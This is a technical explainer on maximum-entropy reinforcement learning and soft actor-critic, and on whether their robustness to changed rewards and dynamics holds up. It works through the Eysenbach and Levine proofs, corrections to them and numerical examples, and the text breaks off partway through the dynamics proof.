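# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and robustness to changes in environment dynamics

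## The objective, the algorithm and the claim

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) gives the agent a second aim of keeping its actions as random as the task allows. Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in 2018, is its best-known algorithm and is often used to control robots and simulated bodies. Many researchers believe MaxEnt RL agents also cope better when the environment at deployment differs from the one in training, for example because the floor is more slippery or an obstacle is in the way.

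### The task and the two objectives

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the claim with a robot arm that must push a puck across a table to a goal. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (the positions and speeds of the arm and the puck) and picks an action $a$ (the commands to the motors). The dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after that action in that state. They depend on friction, the weight of the puck and slack in the joints. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each step, higher when the puck is nearer the goal. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards over one attempt, or episode. In long tasks a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below one, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

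Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent sees the whole state, some deterministic policy always reaches that maximum, so the objective gives no credit for knowing a second way to push the puck. MaxEnt RL changes the objective to

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

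The term $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choice of action is in a given state. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Choosing between two actions with equal probability gives an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and always choosing the same action gives zero. For continuous actions such as motor commands, the entropy can be negative, because a probability density concentrated on a narrow interval takes values above one.

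The weight $\alpha$ is called the temperature, and as it goes to zero the objective becomes the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the best policy in the same way as dividing the temperature by ten. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to learn the task. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution.

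The bonus also counts the policy's entropy in states that the agent has yet to reach. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique that randomises the current choice without regard to later ones. A MaxEnt agent will give up a little reward to reach states where many actions work. For example, the arm could push the puck through the middle of the table, where an inaccurate push does little harm, and keep it away from the edge.

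### Soft values

The solution of this problem has a compact form. Let $Q(s,a)$ stand for the "soft" value of an action: the reward it earns now, plus all the rewards and entropy bonuses that the agent can expect afterwards. The soft value of a state, and the best policy, are then

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\int \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,da,\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

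The probability of an action is thus proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, and $V$ determines the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A second equation defines $Q$ in terms of $V$, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and repeating the two updates leads to the solution. As the temperature approaches zero, the log-integral approaches a maximum over actions, and the method becomes standard value iteration.

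Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the arm can send the puck left, for a $Q$ of 10, or right, for a $Q$ of 9. At a temperature of 1, the agent sends it left 73% of the time. Its expected $Q$ is 9.73 and the entropy bonus adds 0.58, so the soft value of the state is 10.31, slightly higher than the $Q$ of the better route. At a temperature of 10, the split is close to even. At 0.1, the agent sends the puck right about once in 22,000 tries, so in practice it uses only one route.

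### Soft actor-critic, step by step

With continuous motor commands, nobody can compute that integral exactly for every state, so SAC approximates the solution with neural networks. Its critics estimate $Q$, and its actor outputs the policy. The version described below comes from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the original paper.

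The agent samples an action from its current policy, observes the reward and the next state, and stores the transition in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million past transitions. It then draws a random batch of 256 transitions from the buffer and uses it to update its networks.

The critics come first. For each stored transition the actor samples a fresh action $a'$ in the next state, and the algorithm computes a target

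$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big).$$

Training moves the critics' estimates towards $y$. The log-probability term supplies the entropy bonus. It adds more when the sampled action was less likely, so the critics learn higher values for states in which the policy spreads its probability over many actions. To keep training stable, SAC also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, because learned values tend to be too high, and computes targets from slow-moving copies of the critics (marked by bars in the formula).

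The actor update then lowers the average of $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)$, which pulls the policy towards a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. The actor network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the algorithm draws a sample and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. Because the action is a smooth function of the random draw, the critic's gradient with respect to the action can pass back into the actor's parameters. Implementations differ in small ways; for example, the pseudocode in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages the critics at this step, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues take the minimum.

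The last update sets the temperature. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks and shifts as the agent improves, so the follow-up paper replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint: the policy's entropy, averaged over the states it visits, should not fall below a target $\bar{\mathcal H}$. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to reduce

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha\bar{\mathcal H}\big].$$

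This step raises the temperature when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. The target applies only to the average randomness across states, so the agent can act more randomly in some states than in others.

The follow-up paper sets the target entropy at −1 nat per action dimension, for instance −6 for a simulated running body with six motors. This is a modest amount of randomness, since a uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 nat covers an interval of width 0.37, or about 18% of a motor's range from −1 to 1. Because the target per motor is the same on every task, two SAC agents on different tasks can have very different temperatures but similar entropy per motor, which makes it harder to relate robustness to temperature alone.

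After training, many users deploy only the mean action instead of sampling actions from the policy. Both 2018 papers evaluate SAC this way. The original paper reports that the mean action generally earns a higher return, but warns that it need not be the best action for the ordinary objective. So people often test the robustness of a deterministic policy, not the random one that the maximum-entropy objective describes.

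### What counts as robust

Robust reinforcement learning asks for the policy whose worst return is highest over a collection of possible environments. Let $G(\pi;\tilde p,\tilde r)$ be the expected return of a policy under dynamics $\tilde p$ and reward $\tilde r$, and let $\mathcal U$ be the collection of such pairs. The problem that Eysenbach and Levine pose is then

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{(\tilde p,\tilde r)\in\mathcal U}\ G(\pi;\tilde p,\tilde r).$$

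The inner minimum represents an imagined adversary who picks the dynamics $\tilde p$ and the reward $\tilde r$ that hurt the policy most. The adversary chooses from the robust set $\mathcal U$, which usually contains everything within a certain distance of the training problem. The limit on this distance is the adversary's budget. The training dynamics are called the nominal dynamics. A claim that a policy is "robust" is incomplete without a specified robust set, because an adversary with a large enough budget defeats any policy.

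Most experiments report the average return over a set of perturbations, whereas the theorems concern the minimum. Domain randomisation, a popular technique that trains a policy across many simulators with varied physical parameters, raises the average, but a higher average can come with a lower minimum. Suppose one policy for the arm earns 10 on a dry table, 10 on a dusty one and 1 on a wet one, while another earns 6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the second has the higher minimum, 6 against 1.

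The kind of change also matters. In the puck example, a change in reward might move the goal or penalise a previously free part of the table. A change in dynamics, such as more friction, a heavier puck or a barrier, alters what the same command does. A change in observations, such as a knocked camera would cause, gives the agent a false reading but leaves the physics the same. A change in actions makes the motors carry out something other than the command. Changes in actions are mathematically a special case of changes in dynamics, since $p(s'\mid s,a)$ can include the motor fault. The reverse does not hold, because no motor error reproduces every effect of a barrier or a new puck. Evidence that a policy tolerates jittery motors therefore covers only a small part of the dynamics claim.

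The SAC papers use "robustness" in yet another sense, to mean that training succeeds across random seeds and settings. The original paper compares SAC with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid, with five runs of each, and finds that results vary far less between the SAC runs. This consistency is a good reason to use SAC, but it doesn't show how SAC handles changed dynamics, because every run used the same environment for training and testing.

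### How the claim arose

The usual reference for the claim is Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis on predicting human behaviour, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Its abstract recommends a model that meets certain constraints while staying as uncertain as possible, because this "minimizes worst-case predictive log-loss", a penalty for assigning low probability to what people then do. Later papers cite the thesis for more than that. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) list "robustness in the face of uncertain dynamics" among the benefits of random policies and credit Ziebart. The first SAC paper also cites him when it describes maximum-entropy policies as robust "in the face of model and estimation errors". The second SAC paper reports that a walking robot trained on flat ground managed slopes and steps, and attributes this to "entropy maximization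 at training time".

*Soft Actor-Critic*, Google's announcement of the algorithm (Haarnoja and Levine, 2019), calls greater robustness the "most obvious reason" to want maximum-entropy policies in robotics. Its conclusion also offers a second explanation for the robot's robustness, which is that the policies were learned directly in the real world. An agent without an entropy bonus could share that advantage.

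Eysenbach and Levine say that the robustness of MaxEnt RL had only been conjectured before their work. They knew of no earlier proof that it is robust and no earlier account of which disturbances it withstands.

### Three arguments for it

The literature gives three reasons why the claim should hold, often close together. They rest on different mechanisms and lead to different predictions.

One explanation for this robustness is that a MaxEnt policy learns many paths to the goal. With ordinary training, the arm learns a single path for the puck and fails if a barrier blocks it. With MaxEnt training, some of the other paths still work. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) write that such a policy has "more options to recover from perturbations".

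How much this helps depends on whether robustness means worst-case or average performance. Suppose there are two equally good routes and a barrier blocks one of them. A deterministic policy fails whenever the barrier is on its route and succeeds otherwise, while a policy that picks a route at random succeeds half the time wherever the barrier is. An adversary would block the deterministic policy's route, so the random policy does better in the worst case. If the barrier is equally likely to block either route, both policies succeed half the time on average. Randomness improves the average only if the agent can back away after a collision and try the other route, which depends on the task as much as on the entropy.

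It is also unclear whether SAC learns such policies. Its Gaussian actor is poorly suited to choosing either left or right but nothing in between. The 2017 paper called simple distributions of this sort "very limited" and trained a separate network to sample from richer ones. A Gaussian actor can still produce several routes if small random differences early in the push carry the puck to one side or the other.

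An experimenter could test the argument by checking that the trained policy takes distinct routes, then blocking one and measuring the return while still sampling actions from the policy. The natural comparison is the same algorithm at zero temperature. Any advantage over that baseline should shrink or vanish if the arm uses the policy's mean action, which commits it to one path. The advantage should also be absent for changes that affect every route alike, such as a heavier puck.

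The second argument is that an agent trained under its own noise learns to correct for being pushed slightly off course. Google argues in its post that a policy that tolerates "highly random behavior during training" should respond better to surprises later. SAC's critic target samples the next action from the noisy policy, so a path along the edge of the table gets a low value if random pushes tend to send the puck over, and the policy learns to stay farther from the edge. Some algorithms with deterministic actors also add noise while they collect data, but their critics score the noiseless action, so their values are estimates for a future without that noise.

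Unlike the argument about routes, this one should still hold when the agent switches to the mean action, because the agent still keeps clear of the edge when the noise is gone. It predicts the largest benefit for disturbances that resemble the training noise, such as small shoves or jittery motors, and gives less reason to expect a benefit under a lasting shift in friction. The decisive control is an agent trained with the same amount of action noise and a critic that accounts for it, but no entropy bonus. If that agent does equally well on changed dynamics, the noise explains the benefit, and the bonus matters only because it keeps the noise from dying away. Comparing SAC with another algorithm cannot settle this, because the two will usually differ in their critics and in many other ways.

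The remaining, mathematical argument is that the MaxEnt policy is the solution of a game against an adversary. It builds on a result in statistics by Grünwald and Dawid, in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. In their game, a forecaster announces probabilities and an adversary picks the true distribution from a permitted set. The forecaster's loss is greater when the forecast gave the outcome a lower probability. The forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the permitted distribution with the highest entropy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the result to sequences of decisions in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

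In that extension, the adversary chooses how the observed person behaves, but the behavior must match certain averages in the data. The dynamics are known and fixed, and the loss measures prediction error. So the theorem closest to the usual citation doesn't cover a controller's return or a change in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine's earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), applied the game to control, with an adversary who alters the reward, and their 2021 paper extended the analysis to changes in the dynamics.

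Only a proof can establish this argument, and it must specify the robust set and the quantity it guarantees. Experimenters can then search that set for the most harmful member and compare the policy's return with the guarantee. A single return below the guarantee anywhere in the set would refute it, but good returns on a few hand-picked obstacles do not show that it holds in the worst case.

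## Proofs about changed rewards

The game against an adversary has an exact solution when the adversary can change the reward but not the dynamics. In that game, the entropy bonus measures how much acting unpredictably protects the agent. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy therefore also maximises its worst-case return, without training against an adversary.

### From forecasts to rewards

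In Grünwald and Dawid's forecasting game, a forecaster who announces probabilities $q$ for an uncertain event pays $-\log q(x)$ when the outcome is $x$. If the true probabilities are $p$, a correct forecast gives the lowest average payment, which is the entropy of $p$:

$$\mathcal H(p)=\min_q\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big].$$

In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, an adversary forecasts the agent's action with probabilities $q(a\mid s)$ and must then add $-\log q(a\mid s)$ to the agent's reward. The less likely the adversary thinks an action is, the more it has to add. It therefore minimizes the agent's expected return by forecasting the policy exactly, and the average addition is then the policy entropy. So at a temperature of 1, expected reward plus entropy is the lowest return the policy can earn over all rewards of the form $r-\log q$.

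Theorem 4.1 in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper restates the result with a robust set that limits how far the new reward may fall below the old one. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, in *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust* (2021), and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, in *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), also studied the link between regularisation and robustness to changed rewards. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues write in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that both papers analyse the joint entropy of states and actions, which is the policy entropy plus a term for how evenly the agent's visits are spread over states. They add that Brekelmans and colleagues found in experiments that the type of robustness changed with the strength of the regularisation.

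Ashlag and colleagues also note that earlier statements left out either the temperature or the adversary's budget. Their version includes both and a term for the number of actions.

### Deriving the guarantee

Take a single state with $A$ possible actions. Let $\Delta(a)=r(a)-\tilde r(a)$ be the amount the adversary removes from the reward for action $a$, with a negative value meaning that the adversary adds reward. The adversary must keep within the budget $\epsilon$:

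$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1A\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon .$$

The left side is a kind of average of the cuts that gives more weight to large ones. If the adversary cuts the reward for every action by the same amount, the left side equals that amount. If the adversary changes nothing, the left side is zero, so the robust set contains the training reward for any nonnegative budget.

The link to entropy comes from the same formula that gave the soft value of a state:

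$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}=\max_\pi\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)+\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)\Big].$$

The left side is a log-sum-exp function, which is the convex conjugate of negative entropy. For each choice of slopes, the conjugate of a function $f$ gives the largest amount by which a linear function with those slopes exceeds $f$. Here $f$ is $-\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)$ and the slopes are the cuts $\Delta(a)$.

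Because the right side is a maximum over all policies, the bracket for any one policy cannot exceed the left side, and the budget limits the left side to $\epsilon+\alpha\log A$. The policy's average loss, $\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)$, is therefore at most $\epsilon+\alpha\log A-\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)$. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing $\Delta(a)=\alpha\log\pi(a)+\alpha\log A+\epsilon$. The worst-case return and the reward that produces it are then

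$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r]=\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(\pi)-\log A\big)-\epsilon,$$

$$\tilde r^*(a)=r(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)-\alpha\log A-\epsilon .$$

For a task with many states, the same formula holds with the constraint and the entropy averaged over the states that the policy visits.

A uniform policy has entropy $\log A$, so the term in brackets is zero for that policy and negative for every other. With a budget of zero, the adversary cuts the reward of any action that the agent takes with probability above $1/A$ and raises the reward of the rest. Because neither $\alpha\log A$ nor $\epsilon$ depends on the policy, the policy with the best guarantee is the MaxEnt policy, which maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)$.

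The published formulas need small corrections. Ashlag and colleagues include $\alpha\log A$ in the worst-case return but omit it from the worst-case reward, so the two do not match. Eysenbach and Levine claim in Theorem 4.1 that the worst-case return equals the MaxEnt objective for some positive $\epsilon$. By the calculation above, it equals the objective minus $\epsilon$, so the two are equal only when $\epsilon = 0$. Their proof drops a constant when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. This does not change which policy is best.

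Their version also has no $\log A$ term. As a result, with a budget of zero and a finite number of actions, the robust set excludes the training reward. Every reward in the set is higher than the training reward for every action, so each one alone is an easier problem, a caveat given in an appendix to the 2019 paper. With the $\log A$ term, the set includes the training reward and rewards that are worse for some actions.

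### A bandit with two arms

Both of Eysenbach and Levine's papers illustrate the theorem with a bandit, a task in which the agent makes one choice and collects its reward. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1. At a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt policy pulls arm 1 with probability 0.73 and arm 2 with 0.27. The following table uses the version with the $\log A$ term and a budget of zero.

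| Probability of arm 1 | Return on the training reward | Worst-case reward, arm 1 | Worst-case reward, arm 2 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 | no upper limit | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 2.61 | 1.53 |
| 0.73 (MaxEnt) | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If the agent always pulls arm 1, the adversary can lower that arm's reward by almost 0.69 (the logarithm of 2). To do so, it must raise the reward of the other arm, which the agent never pulls. Against the MaxEnt policy, the adversary's best choice is to give both arms a reward of 1.62. The agent then can't gain by changing its probabilities, and the adversary can't gain by changing the reward, so the game is in equilibrium. Compared with always pulling arm 1, the MaxEnt policy's return is 0.27 lower on the training reward and 0.31 higher in the worst case.

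Without the $\log A$ term, the policy is the same, but both arms end up with a reward of 2.31, more than either arm's reward in training. The rewards are higher because this version requires the adversary to add more reward, not because the agent is better protected.

The 2019 paper tests the result on ten random bandits with five arms and noisy rewards. The MaxEnt agent reached the best possible worst-case return. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the other's past behaviour, failed unless it could also see the rewards of the arms it had not pulled. The theorem implies that a MaxEnt agent with accurate reward estimates must succeed here, so the experiment mainly shows that the agent can learn those estimates from noisy data.

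### Motor commands and the mean action

With continuous actions, the volume of the action space replaces $A$. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, the logarithm of that volume is 0.69 nats per motor. SAC's usual target entropy is −1 nat per motor, which is 1.69 nats below the entropy of a uniform policy. For the running body with six motors, the guaranteed reward per step is therefore lower than the reward earned in training by about 10.2 times the temperature, even with a budget of zero.

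The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for an agent that uses only its mean action. With a finite number of actions, a deterministic policy loses at most $\alpha\log A+\epsilon$ in each state. With continuous actions, the loss has no limit, because the adversary can cut the reward by any amount on a narrow enough interval around the chosen action and still stay within its budget. Real changes in reward rarely look like this, since they usually affect neighbouring actions in similar ways. Even so, the proof gives no finite guarantee for SAC when it uses only its mean action, which is how many people deploy it.

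Another example from Eysenbach and Levine shows which changes use little of the adversary's budget. An agent picks a number between −10 and 10 and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance from a preferred value. The adversary moves the preferred value and halves the weight of the penalty. The largest move within the robust set grows roughly with the square root of the budget. If the preferred value starts well inside the range, the version with the $\log A$ term allows a move of about 1.4 at zero budget.

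But suppose the preferred value starts at 0, and the adversary moves it by 1 and leaves the weight alone. This change seems milder, but it needs a budget of about 17 because it cuts the reward at the far end of the range by 21, and the constraint weights the largest cut heavily even if the agent almost never acts there. Halving the penalty needs a much smaller budget because it raises the reward at the extremes. A reward that looks close to the original can therefore lie outside the robust set.

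### What the temperature does

Eysenbach and Levine report in an appendix that, for a given training reward, a higher temperature makes the robust set smaller. They call this "somewhat surprising", since more entropy should presumably mean more robustness. Their set contains the rewards $r+u$, where the additions $u$ are never negative and satisfy

$$\int e^{-u(a)/\alpha}\,da\le 1 .$$

A higher temperature makes each term in the integral larger, so the adversary has to add more reward to meet the condition. In the bandit, an adversary that adds the same amount to both arms must add at least 0.69 to each at a temperature of 1 and at least 1.39 at a temperature of 2.

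The missing $\log A$ term explains the result. In the version that includes the term, this set corresponds to a budget of $-\alpha\log A$, so raising the temperature also tightens the budget. If the budget stays fixed, the set grows with the temperature. Near a temperature of zero, the constraint limits the largest cut to any action's reward. At very high temperatures, it limits only the unweighted average of the cuts, so the adversary can cut one action's reward heavily if it raises the others enough. Ashlag and colleagues prove this growth for state entropy and say that policy entropy appears to behave similarly. It does for a fixed policy and budget, because the left side of the constraint never increases as the temperature rises.

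A higher temperature protects against a larger set of rewards but lowers the guaranteed return. With a budget of zero, the most that the adversary can take from one arm of the bandit is 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.69 at a temperature of 1 and 6.93 at a temperature of 10. The best guaranteed returns at these temperatures are 1.93, 1.62 and 1.51. At a temperature of 10, the agent pulls the better arm only 52% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine make a similar point when they warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing. The theorem does not determine how a designer should trade the size of the set against the guaranteed return.

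### Robust sets that depend on the policy

The constraint in Theorem 4.1 is an average over the states that the policy visits, so every policy has its own robust set. Suppose the budget for an episode is 1 and a policy reaches one corner of the table once in a thousand episodes. The adversary can cut the reward of every action in that corner by 1,000, because the average loss per episode is 1. For a policy that visits the corner once every episode, the same cut would be a thousand times the budget.

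This makes the guarantee hard to use. A designer worried about a particular change in reward cannot check whether the set covers it until the policy exists. When two policies have different guarantees, comparing them also doesn't show how the policies would do on the same changed reward, because each policy's worst return is over a different set of rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine also describe a smaller set of reward functions that is the same for every policy. It applies the constraint separately in every state, with a budget of $\epsilon/T$ per step in an episode of $T$ steps. They describe the adversary as weaker under this constraint, but the worst-case return is no better, because the adversary's most harmful choice spreads the budget evenly over the steps, so it is still allowed. The set in the 2019 theorem is also independent of the policy. The exact result about rewards therefore does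 not need a set that depends on the policy.

A designer may instead start with a list of plausible rewards and want a policy that does well on all of them. In another appendix, Eysenbach and Levine search for a training reward whose robust set contains the whole list. The MaxEnt objective for that training reward is then a lower bound on the worst return over the list. They tried this on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible rewards. The method reached 91% of the best worst-case return, against 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy trained on the lowest reward listed for each arm. It fell short of the optimum because the robust set also contains rewards not on the list. The method also requires solving an extra optimisation problem, so adding an entropy bonus to the original reward would not give this result.

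### Unknown rewards without an adversary

The 2019 paper also proves a result about average performance. An agent faces one of several tasks without knowing which, and tries again until it succeeds, learning nothing from its failures. It assigns each behaviour a probability $p$ of solving the task. If it produces the right behaviour with probability $\pi$, it needs $1/\pi$ attempts on average. The policy that minimises the expected number of attempts chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to $\sqrt p$. MaxEnt RL finds this policy, where the environment allows it, if the reward is $\tfrac12\log p$.

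For example, suppose the correct goal for the puck is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. The best random policy pushes left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always pushes left never succeeds if the goal is on the right. In this setting, randomness partly makes up for a lack of memory, but an agent that remembers its failures does better. It can push left first and then, if that fails, right, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average.

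### Rewards that differ without mattering

The size of a robust set can also overstate how much protection it gives. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different rewards rank all policies in the same order. A standard way to produce such rewards is potential-based shaping, in which a designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change the ranking.

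Liu and colleagues replace each family of equivalent rewards with a single representative, and prove that this leaves the worst-case return unchanged if the potential is zero at the start. They restate the entropy result with an explicit temperature and budget, but without the $\log A$ term. They also cover a penalty for departing from a reference policy, where the formula weights each action by its probability under that policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula becomes the version with the $\log A$ term.

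In experiments, they compared a baseline algorithm with an entropy bonus to a new version that also removed the redundant part of the reward. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the baseline earned an average return of 2,862 on the ordinary task and the new version earned 3,386. They then trained both with large random shifts in the reward and evaluated them on the original reward. The baseline's return fell to −260 and the new version's to −188. Because both versions had the entropy bonus, the comparison measures only the benefit of removing redundancy. The collapse of both is compatible with the theorem, since the guarantee falls by one for each unit of budget and a learning algorithm may not find the optimal policy. But the collapse shows that the exact result offers little reassurance about large changes in reward.

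### Why the theorem does not cover changed dynamics

In all of these proofs, the dynamics are the same in training and in the worst case. The adversary changes the reward in each state, but a given policy still visits each state as often as it did in training. A change in dynamics, such as higher friction or a new barrier, can lead the agent to different states even if the reward function stays the same.

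Suppose the bandit's two arms are two ways to push the puck. Pushing left sends it to a spot worth 2, and pushing right sends it to a spot worth 1. Then the table is tilted so that the left push sends the puck over the edge, where the reward was already −100. The reward function has not changed, so the adversary in the theorem has done nothing. Yet the MaxEnt policy's expected return falls from 1.73 to about −73, far below the guaranteed 1.62. One could describe the tilt as a cut of 102 in the reward for pushing left, but the robust set would then need a budget of about 101 to include it. In a longer task, the equivalent cut would also depend on what the policy does after the push.

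An appendix to the 2019 paper does claim that MaxEnt RL can solve robust problems with changed dynamics. The argument sets the training reward to $\log\pi^*$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the robust problem, and the MaxEnt solution for that reward is $\pi^*$ itself. Finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first, and the argument gives no reason to expect robustness from an agent trained on an ordinary task reward. To show such robustness, Eysenbach and Levine also had to rewrite a change in dynamics as a change in reward.

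## The proof about changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine make that translation from dynamics to reward in Theorem 4.2 of their 2021 paper, then apply the reward result to get a lower bound on the worst-case return. The printed bound is too high because the proof leaves out a term. With the term restored, the theorem is true, but the return it guarantees is usually close to zero in tasks of more than a few steps. Another limitation is that the theorem applies to agents trained on an altered reward that few people use.

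### The theorem

An episode has $T$ steps, the temperature is 1 and every reward must be positive. The agent trains under the nominal dynamics $p$, but in place of the task reward $r$ it receives the pessimistic reward

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a].$$

The last term, the entropy of the next state, measures how unpredictable the outcome of an action is. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can leave it out.

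The logarithm makes the agent cautious. Suppose one route for the puck earns a reward of 4 at every step, while another earns 1 or 9 with equal probability. The second route has a higher average reward (5 versus 4) but a lower average log reward (1.10 versus 1.39). An agent trained on the logarithm would be just as cautious without an entropy bonus.

The theorem also needs a measure of how far changed dynamics $\tilde p$ depart from the training dynamics. For discrete states and actions it is

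$$D(\tilde p)=\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a'}\sum_{s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big],$$

with integrals in place of the inner sums when states and actions are continuous. In each state that the policy visits, the formula divides the old probability of every outcome of every action by the new one, adds up the ratios and takes the logarithm. The robust set contains all dynamics with $D(\tilde p)\le\epsilon$, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. As with rewards, this set depends on the policy, but it contains a smaller set that does not, in which every state stays within $\epsilon/T$.

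Write $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the MaxEnt objective under dynamics $p$ and reward $r$. The theorem states that for some $\epsilon>0$,

$$\min_{D(\tilde p)\le\epsilon}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big).$$

Running an unmodified MaxEnt algorithm on the pessimistic reward maximises the right side of the inequality. If the inequality held, training would therefore raise a lower bound on worst-case performance under the original reward.

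### From changed dynamics to changed reward

The first step of the proof is importance weighting, which expresses the return under the changed dynamics as a weighted average over training episodes. Let $R$ be the sum of rewards in an episode, and let $w_t$ be the probability of the transition at step $t$ under the changed dynamics divided by its probability under the training dynamics. Then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}[R]=\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[R\prod_t w_t\Big].$$

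An episode that becomes twice as likely under the new dynamics gets twice the weight. If the new dynamics can produce outcomes that never occur in training, the weighted average omits them. Since all rewards are positive, the omission only makes the average too low, so the lower bound still holds.

The authors then take logarithms and twice use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The first use moves the logarithm inside the expectation and turns the product of weights into a sum. The second replaces the logarithm of the average reward per step with the average log reward. Together they give

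$$\log\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}[R]\ \ge\ \log T+\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\tfrac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\log w_t\Big)\Big].$$

Every expectation on the right is taken under the training dynamics. The adversary's change now appears as an extra reward for each transition, which is negative when the change makes the transition less likely.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how much the two inequalities loosen the bound. At each step the puck lands on a spot with reward 4 or a spot with reward 1 with equal probability, and the adversary lowers the probability of the better spot from 1/2 to 1/4. For one step, the true expected return is 1.75 and the bound is 1.73. Over ten independent steps, the true expected return is 17.5, but the bound is only 4.75. Each further step multiplies the bound per step by 0.87, while the true expected reward per step stays the same.

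In the last step, the adversary minimises the right side within its budget. This is the same problem as in the reward proof, except that the adversary now chooses a value for each pair of action and next state. The duality therefore gives the joint entropy of the action and next state, which is the policy entropy plus the next-state entropy. The policy entropy becomes the MaxEnt bonus, and the next-state entropy becomes the second term of the pessimistic reward.

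The adversary's new probabilities must also sum to one. Eysenbach and Levine argue that this requirement makes no difference, but they mistakenly move a quantity that depends on the action outside an integral over actions. Their bound still holds, because dropping the requirement gives the adversary more choices. This can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a lower bound on the new minimum is also a lower bound on the original one.

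### The missing term

A more serious error occurs when the authors replace the limit on $D$ with a penalty. They add $D$ to the adversary's objective, let the adversary choose freely, and treat the minimum of the new problem as the minimum of the old one. The two differ by $\epsilon$. For any dynamics in the robust set, the objective plus $D$ is at least the penalised minimum, and $D$ is at most $\epsilon$, so the objective alone is at least the penalised minimum minus $\epsilon$. The corrected bound is

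$$\min_{D(\tilde p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}[R]\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T-\epsilon\big),$$

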